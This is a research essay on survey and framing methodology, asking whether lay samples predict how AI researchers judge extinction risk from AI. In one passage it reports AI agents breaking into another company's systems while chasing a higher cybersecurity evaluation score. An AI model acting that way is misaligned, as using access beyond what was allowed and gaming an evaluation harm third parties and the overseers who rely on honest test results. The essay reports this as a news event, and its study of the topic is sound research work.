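The largest format effect on extinction estimates comes from lay people. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that ran in 2022, also surveyed college graduates. Some gave the probability of human extinction as a percentage. Others saw the odds of various rare events as examples and answered in the form "1 in X". The percentage estimates were higher by a factor of almost a million, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

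Based on this result, Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training may protect AI researchers from framing effects, but this is untested. A new survey could test it by giving a random half of the researchers the odds form with the same examples.

A study comparing AI researchers with lay people would have to choose a scale in advance, because the choice would decide the result. Suppose the odds form lowered lay people's median from 5% to 1 in 20 million and researchers' median from 5% to 1 in 1,000. In percentage points, the two groups would have moved almost equally, by 5.0 and 4.9, but in log-odds lay people would have moved by about 14 and researchers by about 4.

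More ordinary changes of format also matter. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of the American public in 2024, with about 570 people in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read an argument, and then estimated it again. Some typed a number, some used a slider, and some chose a range by pressing a button.

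People who used the buttons gave substantially lower estimates from the start. Nathan Young, who wrote the arguments with AI Impacts, thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. If so, other ranges could raise estimates. At the Harvard event where Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience, the lowest option was "under 5%" and four of the seven options were above 40%.

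People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set it to the same number twice. This noise would make any group look more changeable than it is. If researchers typed their answers and lay people used a slider, lay people would seem easier to move even if the argument had the same effect on both groups.

The post does not explain how people ended up with their format, and AI Impacts calls the exercise small and scrappy. The exercise is decent evidence that format affects lay people's judgments, but it does not show by how much.

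### What arguments do to lay people

In the largest of these polls, 65% of people kept their estimate after reading an argument, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. With 500 people, chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about 6% of the time. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as being about the threat from advanced AI, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the least effective at raising estimates, yet lay people rated it the third most compelling. Their ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether an argument has any content. If researchers turned out not to find the decoy compelling, that would be a clear advantage of expertise, but one unrelated to how far their estimates move.

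Counterarguments moved estimates more than arguments did. The first poll listed objections under each argument, and 21 of the 40 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Once AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates tended to rise. The polls ran one after another without random assignment, so something else may have changed between them. Still, the reversal suggests that lay readers who see both sides can end up with lower estimates than they started with. If researchers think of their own objections to a one-sided message, it may lower their estimates for the same reason.

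The argument from expert opinion, that experts give substantial credence (such as 5%) to human extinction, did worst of all. It was meant to raise concern, but the median starting estimate in the polls was 11% and the mean was 24%. Most people were therefore hearing that experts were less worried than they were, which is a sensible reason to lower one's estimate.

The same sentence would probably leave AI researchers where they are, because their median is already 5%. An experimenter who showed it to both groups would find that only lay people moved, and might credit training when the groups had only started from different estimates. Such differences are common. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 people who had published machine learning papers and 400 registered US voters about the same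 18 risks. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging, and the gap in likelihood was especially wide for existential risks. Everyone read the same wording, so the survey didn't test framing effects. It does show that a message giving a specific level of risk will usually differ from voters' estimates in one direction and from researchers' estimates in the other.

### What arguments do to researchers

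One experiment has randomly assigned arguments about AI risk to technical experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read a short text and rated the statements again.

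Three of the texts were warnings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, on the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

The fourth, which served as a control, was a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, with no mention of human extinction.

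Concern rose slightly after the readings, but neither the rise nor the differences between the texts were statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews and resist changing them, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people reached the second round of ratings, about 22 per text. If one text had moved people by 0.6 standard deviations more than another, the size of the effect in the disease problem, a comparison of the final ratings would have detected the difference only about half the time. Using the earlier ratings as well improves the odds, but a modest effect could still have gone unnoticed. The study also had no lay group. Lay people in the AI Impacts polls hardly moved after a short argument, and they might have hardly moved after these texts too.

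People who have just written down an opinion also tend to repeat it when asked again. This would hide a text's effect on both researchers and lay people. An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking half of the sample only once, after the reading.

Field also measured which ideas the experts knew, and many had less prior exposure to the arguments (pretreatment) than AI researchers are usually assumed to have. Of these experts, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as preserving itself. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue what humans want. If that is typical of the field, many researchers would meet some of the central arguments for the first time in an experiment. Their reactions could then be as large as a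 newcomer's, or larger if they follow the reasoning better.

The experts who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The worry may have come before the familiarity, as it may have in the 2023 survey. The safety researchers in the sample, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the survey, knew the terms and held the most worried views. These results therefore don't show that explaining the ideas to researchers would make them more worried. The correlation between familiarity and agreeing that risks are overstated was also weak (−0.23 for instrumental convergence).

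Some experts' written comments fit what we would expect from people with firm priors or a trained eye. One expert objected that a reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and pointed out that the same logic applied to Moore's law would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. Another compared the reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's predictions, which rest on comparing the number of transistors on a chip with the number of neurons in a brain. Lay readers might notice how vivid a scenario is and miss the extrapolation. But we can't tell from a few voluntary comments how often experts reason this way.

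### Newcomers, old hands and a question asked too late

At the Harvard event, people's estimates rose less the more they said they already knew about the subject. All the groups began with similar estimates, so differences in starting point can't explain this pattern.

However, the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the talk. People who had just changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, while people who hadn't might have overestimated it, which could explain some of the pattern. Kestin and Soares could have ruled this out by asking before the talk.

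Of the 129 people who answered before the talk, 40 did not answer afterwards. If people who found the case weak were more likely to drop out, the average shift of 6 points is too high. Nobody assigned people to hear the talk or to know the subject, so we can't separate the effect of knowledge from the kind of person who acquires it.

Everyone rated their confidence in their estimate before the talk, so the data could be used to test whether familiar people moved less because their opinions were firmer. If that were the reason, people who started out confident should have moved less whatever their familiarity. Kestin and Soares don't report whether initial confidence predicted who moved. They do report that confidence rose most among newcomers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and that people whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident.

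### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the organisers of the forecasting tournament exposed people to much more argument than a 13-minute talk can offer. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried participants were all domain experts. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record of predicting world events. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued, online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31.

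The sceptics and the worried experts barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried expert's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason.

The experts, who were the worried group, moved 250 times as far as the sceptical generalists in percentage points. In log-odds the experts moved 0.29 and the generalists 0.18, which is hardly a difference with 11 people in each group. We also can't attribute all of the experts' shift to the arguments. Six of the experts lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The project had no third group that spent the same eight weeks reading the news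 without debating anyone, which would have shown how much of the change was due to events.

The participants also differ from typical AI researchers and lay people. The organisers picked them because they disagreed strongly, which favours people with firm opinions. Staff at the project's funder and the effective altruism community, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, had recommended the worried experts, so they are not typical machine learning researchers. The superforecasters are not typical lay people either, since few members of the public have as much practice with small probabilities. The collaboration is good evidence that people with firm opinions can barely change their views after dozens of hours of argument, but not that technical expertise is the reason, because most of the sceptics had none and moved just as little.

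Both sides regarded news that their own peers had changed their minds by 2030 as highly informative about the risk. The organisers think this is most likely because people trust their peers to have spotted new evidence, though wanting to agree with their peers could produce the same answers. Either way, a researcher's estimate may depend more on who signs a message than on how it words the risk. An experimenter could test this by giving researchers the same argument, attributed to a respected machine learning colleague for a random half and to a campaigner for the rest, and doing the same with a lay sample.

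## Can student and lay samples predict how senior researchers respond?

Nobody has tested the same messages about AI risk on both a lay sample and senior machine learning researchers, so there is no direct answer. The best substitutes are experiments that political scientists ran on both officials and the public. By analogy, they suggest that a lay sample gives a reasonable first guess at the direction of an effect but an unreliable estimate of its size. Hardly any evidence covers whether a lay sample also predicts which messages work best, which someone choosing between arguments needs to know.

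### Direction, size and ranking

Suppose an experimenter tests three messages on lay people and wants to predict how researchers will respond. The table shows how many points each message adds to concern about AI, with invented numbers and two versions of how researchers might turn out:

| Message | Lay people | Researchers, version A | Researchers, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8 | 4 | 2 |
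| Job losses | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 | 1 | 8 |

In version A, the lay sample gets the direction and ranking of the effects right but doubles the size of every effect. In version B, it gets the direction and average size exactly right but the ranking wrong, so a campaigner who relied on it would send researchers the least effective message. Someone correcting a survey of researchers for its question format needs the size of the effect and has nothing to rank.

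Sampling error can change how messages rank even when the audience stays the same. If two messages have true effects of 4 and 5 points, and an experiment estimates each with a standard error of 2 points, the weaker message has about a 36% chance of appearing stronger. So a ranking from a lay sample that doesn't replicate among researchers might not have replicated in a second lay sample either.

Showing researchers only the arguments that did best in a lay test also discards any argument that works only on people who can follow it, such as the invented argument that moved lay people by 3 points and experts by 10.

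O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and compared their answers with a 2023 survey of the UK public. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three main harms, and their choices first differed at the fourth. But we can't tell from people's worries which messages would change their minds most. A message about disinformation may have little effect because both groups already worry about it.

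The direction of an effect can depend on what people already believe. The message that experts give extinction a 5% chance, for example, would raise estimates that start below 5% and lower those that start above it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked experts, superforecasters and the public, in a survey that opened in April 2026, when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median year for a 50% chance was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. A message reporting the experts' date should therefore move the public's forecasts earlier and the superforecasters' later. The three groups nearly agreed on how long a task AI would manage by the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, so a message about that number would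 have little effect on any of them.

### Politicians and the public

The largest comparison of elites and lay people is *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022). Kertzer collected 26 studies of randomised experiments that researchers had run both on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on the public or another convenient sample. For each of the 162 treatments, Kertzer subtracted the effect on one group from the effect on the other.

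The two effects differed significantly in 39 of the 162 pairs (24%). With that many tests, about 8 would pass the usual 5% threshold even if elites and the public always responded identically. Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences. Only 19 pairs (12%) met the corrected threshold, a p-value below roughly 0.006, so in 88% of cases the elites' response did not differ significantly in size from the public's.

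This is weaker support for lay samples than it sounds. Suppose that elites always move half as far as the public, by 5 points instead of 10, and that each experiment has 100 elites and 1,000 members of the public. The estimated difference would have a standard error of about 10 points, so about 92% of such experiments would show no significant difference, even though elites were half as responsive in every one. The correction doesn't help, because it only protects against false claims of a difference.

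### What the replication changed

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, went back through the studies and removed 23 treatments that could not reveal a political difference. Some of these were placebos. For example, one experiment gave people newspaper opinion pieces and also measured their views on issues that the pieces didn't discuss, where nobody expected an effect. Guntermann and Lenz then combined similar treatments from the same study, which makes small elite samples go further, and counted again:

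| Treatments | Significant differences before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's | 39 of 162 (24%) | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After exclusions and combining | 32 of 90 (36%) | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Only those that significantly moved the public | 13 of 28 (46%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only those that significantly moved the elites | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Guntermann and Lenz concluded that Kertzer's claim held after the exclusions and the combining, since most pairs still did not differ significantly. Their larger objection is that few of the treatments affected either group. If two groups both ignore a message, their similar results don't show whether they would respond alike to a message that works. The effects differed in 7% of cases when neither group responded significantly and in 63% when both did.

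The 63% figure probably overstates how often elites and the public differ. As with the 36 intelligence agents, chance inflates some of the effects that reach significance in a small sample, which makes them look further from the public's. Guntermann and Lenz also warn that 28 or 30 treatments are too few for strong conclusions. The true frequency could be well below 63% and still far above 12%.

For framing effects, the more encouraging subset is the experiments that tested psychological biases already found in both elites and the public. By subtraction, these included 24 treatments, and the effects of 5 (21%) differed significantly between the two groups before correction, compared with 27 of the other 66 (41%). This gap could be chance, but it fits the experiments on accountants and philosophers, who responded to equivalence frames about as much as other people did. A lay sample may be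 a better guide to how researchers respond to "90% survive" and "10% die" than to how they respond to an argument.

Another study in the collection shows that lay samples can mispredict how politicians respond. In Steven Rosenzweig's experiment, members of the public expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought that supporting it might, if anything, help a candidate. Guntermann and Lenz suggest that misjudging voters in this way may even encourage politicians to foster violence.

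### Similar opinions, different movement

Kertzer also compared the opinions that elites and the public hold when nobody has tried to influence them. Across 12 waves of US foreign policy surveys, the correlation between elite and public opinion ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the apparent gap between elites and the public therefore came from demographics rather than from being a leader.

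Guntermann and Lenz compared the control groups in the experiments and found a correlation of 0.87 between elite and public answers. This is good evidence that lay opinion tracks elite opinion across issues, but weaker evidence of how far a treatment will move each group. A correlation also doesn't reveal a constant gap. If elites gave answers 10 points higher than the public on every question, the correlation would still be 1.

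A newer experiment measured both opinions and movement. Peez, in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, asked 253 staff in the US executive branch and 1,004 members of the public whether they supported increasing sanctions on Russia. The survey ran from November 2022 to January 2023, when the war in Ukraine was prominent in the news. Some people in each group, chosen at random, first read that 80% of the public favoured an increase:

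| | Support without the poll | Support with the poll | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive staff | 68.0% | 76.3% | 8.3 points |
| Public | 54.8% | 70.4% | 15.6 points |

A test of the poll on the public alone would have given the right direction for its effect on the staff but nearly double the size. Part of the gap is because more of the staff already supported an increase, which left fewer to persuade. The staff still moved less after accounting for this. The poll's effect was equivalent to winning over 26% of the staff and 35% of the public who did not already support an increase, and the shift in log-odds was 0.42 for the staff and 0.67 for the public.

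Peez describes the public as far more responsive than officials, but the experiment is too small to establish this. The observed gap is 7 points. If half of each group read the poll, a rough calculation gives a range for the true gap from 20 points to 5 points in the opposite direction. The result is compatible with officials ignoring polls or responding to them slightly more than the public does.

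### Students and online panels

Psychologists have relied on students for decades, but students may not represent the public. In 1986 David Sears warned that students have less settled attitudes than older adults and are more likely to comply with authority, so experiments on them could exaggerate how easily people change their minds. A senior researcher with long-held opinions should differ from a student on both counts even more than the average adult does.

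James Druckman and Cindy Kam replied to this kind of criticism in *Students as Experimental Participants* (2011). They argue that an unusual sample matters only if the trait that makes it unusual also changes the effect. If a message moves everybody by 4 points, a student sample will give the right estimate however little the students resemble the public. If the effect depends on political knowledge, students can still be useful, as long as their knowledge varies enough for the experimenter to see how the effect changes with it. Student samples mislead when the effect depends on something that hardly varies among students.

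Druckman and Kam defended using students to predict how the public responds, but their condition is much harder to meet when predicting how AI researchers respond. Undergraduates' knowledge of machine learning ranges from none to a lot, so an experiment on them can show whether that much knowledge changes the effect. But none of them has spent 20 years in the field, so if seniority changes the effect, as it might have among the economists registering for a conference, no student sample of any size will show it.

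Online panels have been a good guide to how the public responds. In *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (2015), Kevin Mullinix, Thomas Leeper and colleagues compared 20 experiments run on both a national sample and people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Many of the effects were similar in the two samples.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, considered two explanations for why online panels and nationally representative samples often give similar average effects. Either effects hardly vary from person to person, or they vary a lot but for reasons unrelated to who joins an online panel. The study used 27 pairs of studies with more than 100,000 responses to compare effects in subgroups defined by traits such as age, education and political party. With some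 exceptions, treatments had similar effects across subgroups, which favours the first explanation.

These subgroups were too broad to show whether researchers respond like the public. People with university degrees include nurses, accountants and historians, few of whom had any professional stake in the subject of the experiment. A treatment can affect graduates and non-graduates equally but still affect the few graduates who work on its subject quite differently. Subgroup estimates are also imprecise, so moderate differences can go unnoticed.

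Differences in attention may also keep effect sizes from carrying over to senior researchers. If a message moves people who read it by 6 points, but a third of an online panel clicks through without reading, the measured effect will be 4 points. Researchers who agree to take part may read more carefully, or they may skim. Experimenters can at least check whether both groups read the message by asking a simple question about it afterwards.

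### Reweighting a lay sample

Statisticians have a method for carrying an effect from one group to another when the groups differ in known ways. The experimenter estimates the effect in each subgroup of the sample, then averages these effects using the subgroups' shares in the target group:

effect in target group = sum over subgroups of (subgroup's share of target group × effect in subgroup)

Suppose a message raises concern about AI by 6 points among people without a technical degree, who make up 90% of a lay sample, and by 3 points among the 10% who have one. The average effect in the sample is

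0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7 points

Nearly all machine learning researchers have technical degrees. If respondents without technical degrees get a weight of 0 and those with them get a weight of 1, instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted framing effect on researchers is 3 points, about half the sample average.

This correction makes the estimate more relevant but much less precise. If the sample has 1,000 people, the figure of 3 points comes from only 100 of them. For a yes-or-no question that about half of people answer yes, the standard error of the effect with 100 people is about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −17 to 23 points. Recruiting more people with technical degrees would narrow that range, and it is cheaper than recruiting researchers.

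The answer also depends on which traits the experimenter measures. Suppose a quarter of the people with technical degrees had already heard the argument, and that it moved them by 0 points and the other three quarters by 4. Their average is still 3. But if 80% of researchers have heard the argument, the prediction for researchers falls to

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points

The same data give an estimate of 5.7 points with no adjustment, 3 points after adjusting for degrees, and 0.8 points after adjusting for both degrees and prior exposure.

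### When nobody in the sample is like the target

Reweighting works only if people in a subgroup respond like the members of the target group who share their traits. The lay people with technical degrees may be web developers, civil engineers and retired chemists, but none is a senior machine learning researcher. Applying their 3-point effect to researchers assumes that years spent building AI systems make no further difference, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

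The sample can't settle this, because several assumptions fit it equally well:

| Assumption about senior researchers | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| They respond like other people with technical degrees | 3 points |
| Research experience halves the effect again | 1.5 points |
| Research experience takes off another 3 points | 0 points |
| They follow the argument better than anyone in the sample and find it convincing | Possibly more than 6 points |

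A larger lay sample doesn't narrow the range of plausible effects on senior researchers. With a million respondents, the experimenter would know the effect on people with technical degrees almost exactly but would still have to guess the effect on researchers. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap between the sample and the target group.

In Peez's study, where the two groups overlapped somewhat, matching the executive staff with members of the public who resembled them reduced the gaps between the groups. Some of the difference therefore came from demographics, as Kertzer had found for foreign policy opinions. But a citizen with an official's age, education and income still hasn't spent years in government, so any remaining gap could come from the job or from traits that the matching left out.

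An experimenter who can't reach senior researchers could recruit people at several stages towards that career, such as computer science students, software engineers and doctoral students in machine learning. If the framing effect shrank steadily from one stage to the next, it would be more reasonable to guess that the effect is even smaller in senior researchers. The guess could still be wrong, because becoming a professor or leading a team might change people in ways that earlier stages don't.

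### University or frontier laboratory?

"AI researchers" is also too broad a group to predict as a whole. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. If a message raised concern by 4 points in the larger group and 1 point in the smaller one, the average would be 3.3 points, which would mislead anyone trying to persuade the staff of an AI company.

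Industry and academic researchers had similar views on most questions. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their greatest worry about AI, 7% of those in industry and 4% of those in universities mentioned hype, while 9% in industry and 7% in universities mentioned jobs. In industry, 43% thought companies should need creators' explicit permission to use their work as training data, compared with 47% in universities. Industry researchers were, however, more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

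The survey measured opinions and did not test whether a message would change them more in one sector than in another. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6% started the survey, and O’Donovan and colleagues expect that those who answered were more interested in its subject than other researchers. "Firms" includes many businesses that only use AI, so the answers may not represent the few companies that build the most advanced models.

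Evidence about those companies comes mostly from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research and set off a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth.

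This difference might come from seniority as much as from the workplace. The seven people then working at leading companies were all research scientists, while five of the nine academics were PhD students and one was a postdoctoral fellow. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, mostly because they had worked on related topics or another participant had recommended them. The sample is useful for learning what arguments researchers make, but not for estimating what share of either group believes them.

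The split between company researchers and academics still matters for predicting framing effects. Many company researchers already expect AI to automate AI research soon, so a message warning of this would have little room to change their views. Sceptical academics have more room to change their views but may give the message less weight. It is therefore unclear which group would shift more, and a lay sample contains neither. Wording could also matter. Two participants, both academics, disliked the term "intelligence explosion", though two people are too few to show a pattern.

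### Researchers' views in 2026

Predictions about researchers can also go out of date. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026) reported a higher count a day after publication, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and a later copy of the statement lists 1,386. The signatories include senior staff such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

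The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Their reasons for signing differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted it to be common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

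People who want a slowdown now and people who want only the option of one later might both sign a request for tools. Nobody randomly varied the wording, so we can't tell how many of the signatories would also have signed a call for an immediate slowdown. Because the signatories chose to sign, the number of signatures alone doesn't show what share of their colleagues agreed.

The statement came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

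The 2023 and 2026 surveys that seem to show growing caution asked different questions, and so did one in between:

| When | What researchers answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about the future | 35% chose a slower one |
| 2024 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | About 40% said no and 29% said yes |
| 2026 | Whether to slow or stop the most advanced development | More than half were in favour |

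The 2024 figures, reported by Tech Brew (2025), come from the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. Someone who rejects developing AI "as quickly as possible" may be content with the current pace, so the 40% can't be compared with the majority Sandle reported in November 2026. The three surveys may also have reached different kinds of researchers. Opinion probably shifted, given the breach, the letter and the November result, but the table can't show by how much.

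Such a shift would change how researchers respond to messages as well as what they think. In the formula for firm opinions, a message moves a person by w times its distance from their earlier view. Suppose that in 2024 a warning about losing control of AI lies 20 points above what both groups think. If w is 0.5 for lay people and 0.2 for researchers, the warning moves lay people by 10 points and researchers by 4. If events then raise researchers' estimates by 10 points but not lay people's, the same warning moves researchers by only 2.

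An analyst who learned in 2024 that researchers move 40% as far as lay people would now predict an effect twice as large as the real one. The error could also go the other way, because a researcher who has watched an AI system break into another company's computers may find warnings more credible than before, which would raise w. Predicting researchers' responses from lay results therefore requires recent data from both groups, collected at about the same time and with the same wording.

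## How large a study would show that the effect is smaller in researchers?

An experimenter who asks each person a single question needs about 6,300 machine learning researchers to show that wording shifts their judgments half as much as lay people's. Even with unlimited lay respondents, the experiment needs about 3,100 researchers, more than the 2,778 who answered the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Asking each person about several messages can cut the number to around 2,000. But a larger sample doesn't help if, for example, researchers' estimates are already so low that they can hardly fall.

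### One effect and the gap between two

Suppose people answer on a scale from 0 to 100, their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a change of wording moves lay people's average answer by 5 points. Answers to the 2023 extinction questions had similar standard deviations, from 22 to 26 points. The experimenter uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real.

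If n people read each version, the average answer to one version has a variance of 25²/n. The effect is the difference between two averages, and their variances add:

variance of the effect = 2 × 25² / n

The standard error is the square root of this. An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting 5 points equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

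n = 2 × 25² × 7.85 / 5² = 392 people per version

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

To find out whether the effect is smaller in researchers, the experimenter needs four cells, one for each version in each group. The gap between the two effects combines four averages, so its variance is 4 × 25²/n. If researchers move by 2.5 points instead of 5, the gap is 2.5 points, and

n = 4 × 25² × 7.85 / 2.5² = 3,140 people per cell

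Two of the cells contain researchers, so the study requires 6,280 researchers and as many lay people. With unlimited lay respondents, the lay averages would add no variance, so the variance of the gap would fall to 2 × 25²/n. The experimenter would then need 1,570 researchers per version, or 3,140 in all.

As *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains, the sample size depends heavily on whether one group's effect is partly smaller, absent or reversed:

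| Researchers' true effect | Gap | Researchers needed, with equal numbers of lay people | Researchers needed, with unlimited lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 6,280 | 3,140 |
| 3.75 points | 1.25 points | 25,120 | 12,560 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed size of the effect in lay people. If that effect were 3.2 points, the difference between two of the 2023 extinction questions, a study would need about 15,300 researchers and as many lay people to show that the effect is half as large in researchers.

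Detecting that the effect is half as large in researchers takes 12,560 people in total, 16 times the 785 needed to detect the lay effect alone. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized this rule in a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. As a 2023 post explains, the gap between two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If the gap is also half as large as the overall effect, the experimenter must cut that standard error to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many people.

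In the 2018 post's example, a study has 80% power to detect an effect, and the difference between men's and women's effects is half as large as the effect itself. The study has only about 10% power to detect that difference. The estimated difference must be at least 2.8 times the true one to reach significance, so a small study that does find shrinkage will probably exaggerate it.

Existing surveys fall well short of these numbers. If the effect were half as large in researchers, a survey with the 582 researchers and 825 members of the public that Dreksler and colleagues recruited would have about a 15% chance of detecting the difference. With 2,778 researchers and an unlimited number of members of the public, the chance would be 75%, but only if every researcher answered the same question. In 2023, each researcher answered one of three.

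### Asking before and after

Most of the 25-point spread comes from differences in how worried people already are about AI. An experimenter can subtract much of it by measuring each person's view before they read a message, or by asking each person both versions of a question.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared these designs with the usual one, where each person answers once, after the message. Across six studies, asking twice gave much more precise estimates and about the same effects. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then tested the claim on 13,163 Americans. Asking twice cut the standard error by about half, but it also shrank the effects by about 20%.

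The savings depend on what people answer twice. When people gave an opinion before and after one message, the standard error fell by 41% and the effect by 25%. When people answered both wordings of a question, the figures were 58% and 17%. The required sample is proportional to the square of the standard error divided by the effect, so

- asking before and after multiplies it by (0.59/0.75)² = 0.62, which reduces 6,280 researchers to about 3,900;
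- asking both wordings multiplies it by (0.42/0.83)² = 0.26, which reduces 6,280 to about 1,600.

These savings assume that asking twice shrinks the effect by the same proportion in researchers and lay people, which is doubtful. After some of the experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed. Asking twice had shrunk the effect by 54% among those who answered correctly and by 2% among the rest. If wording moves researchers and lay people equally, by 5 points, but 80% of researchers and 50% of lay people remember their first answer well enough to answer correctly, the experiment would find an effect of 2.8 points in researchers and 3.6 in lay people. The experimenter might then mistake a difference in memory for an effect of expertise.

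Jordan and colleagues warn that the recall result is suggestive, because people answered the recall question after the message, and the message may have affected who answered correctly. They also found that putting more unrelated questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage. All their surveys were short, though, so a gap of a week might work better.

Answering both wordings also risks carry-over, in which the first wording affects the answer to the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show when this matters. Carry-over does no harm if it's the same on average whichever wording comes first. Otherwise, an analysis that combines everyone's answers gives

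estimated effect = true effect + half the difference in carry-over between the two orders

If that difference is −2 points among researchers and zero among lay people, researchers will seem to move 1 point less than they really do.

Experimenters often test for carry-over and combine the first and second answers if they find none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unreliable, because the test is usually weaker than the test for the effect itself. They used data from an experiment that called the same spending "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and subtracted 0.2 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answers of everyone who had seen the wordings in one order. The test still didn't detect carry-over. They recommend reporting how large the difference in carry-over would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The first answers alone are also a valid experiment, so an experimenter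 can check whether they agree with the combined result.

### Showing several messages to each person

A safer way to get more data from each researcher is to ask about several messages, showing one version of each. If the experimenter randomly picks the version separately for each message, four messages per person give about as much information on the average effect as four times as many people with one message each. The study would then need 1,570 researchers instead of 6,280, and nobody would see two versions of the same message.

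Carry-over is still possible, because a message about extinction may change how people read the next one. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* reports two experiments in which people gave their opinion repeatedly as they read arguments about a policy. The effects were larger than in the usual design, apparently because people revised their opinions when asked again. Repeated questions can therefore inflate an effect as well as shrink it, so different topics in random order are safer than four arguments about one topic. Fatigue seems to be a smaller worry, given the result of *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026), which covers five surveys with 15,159 people.

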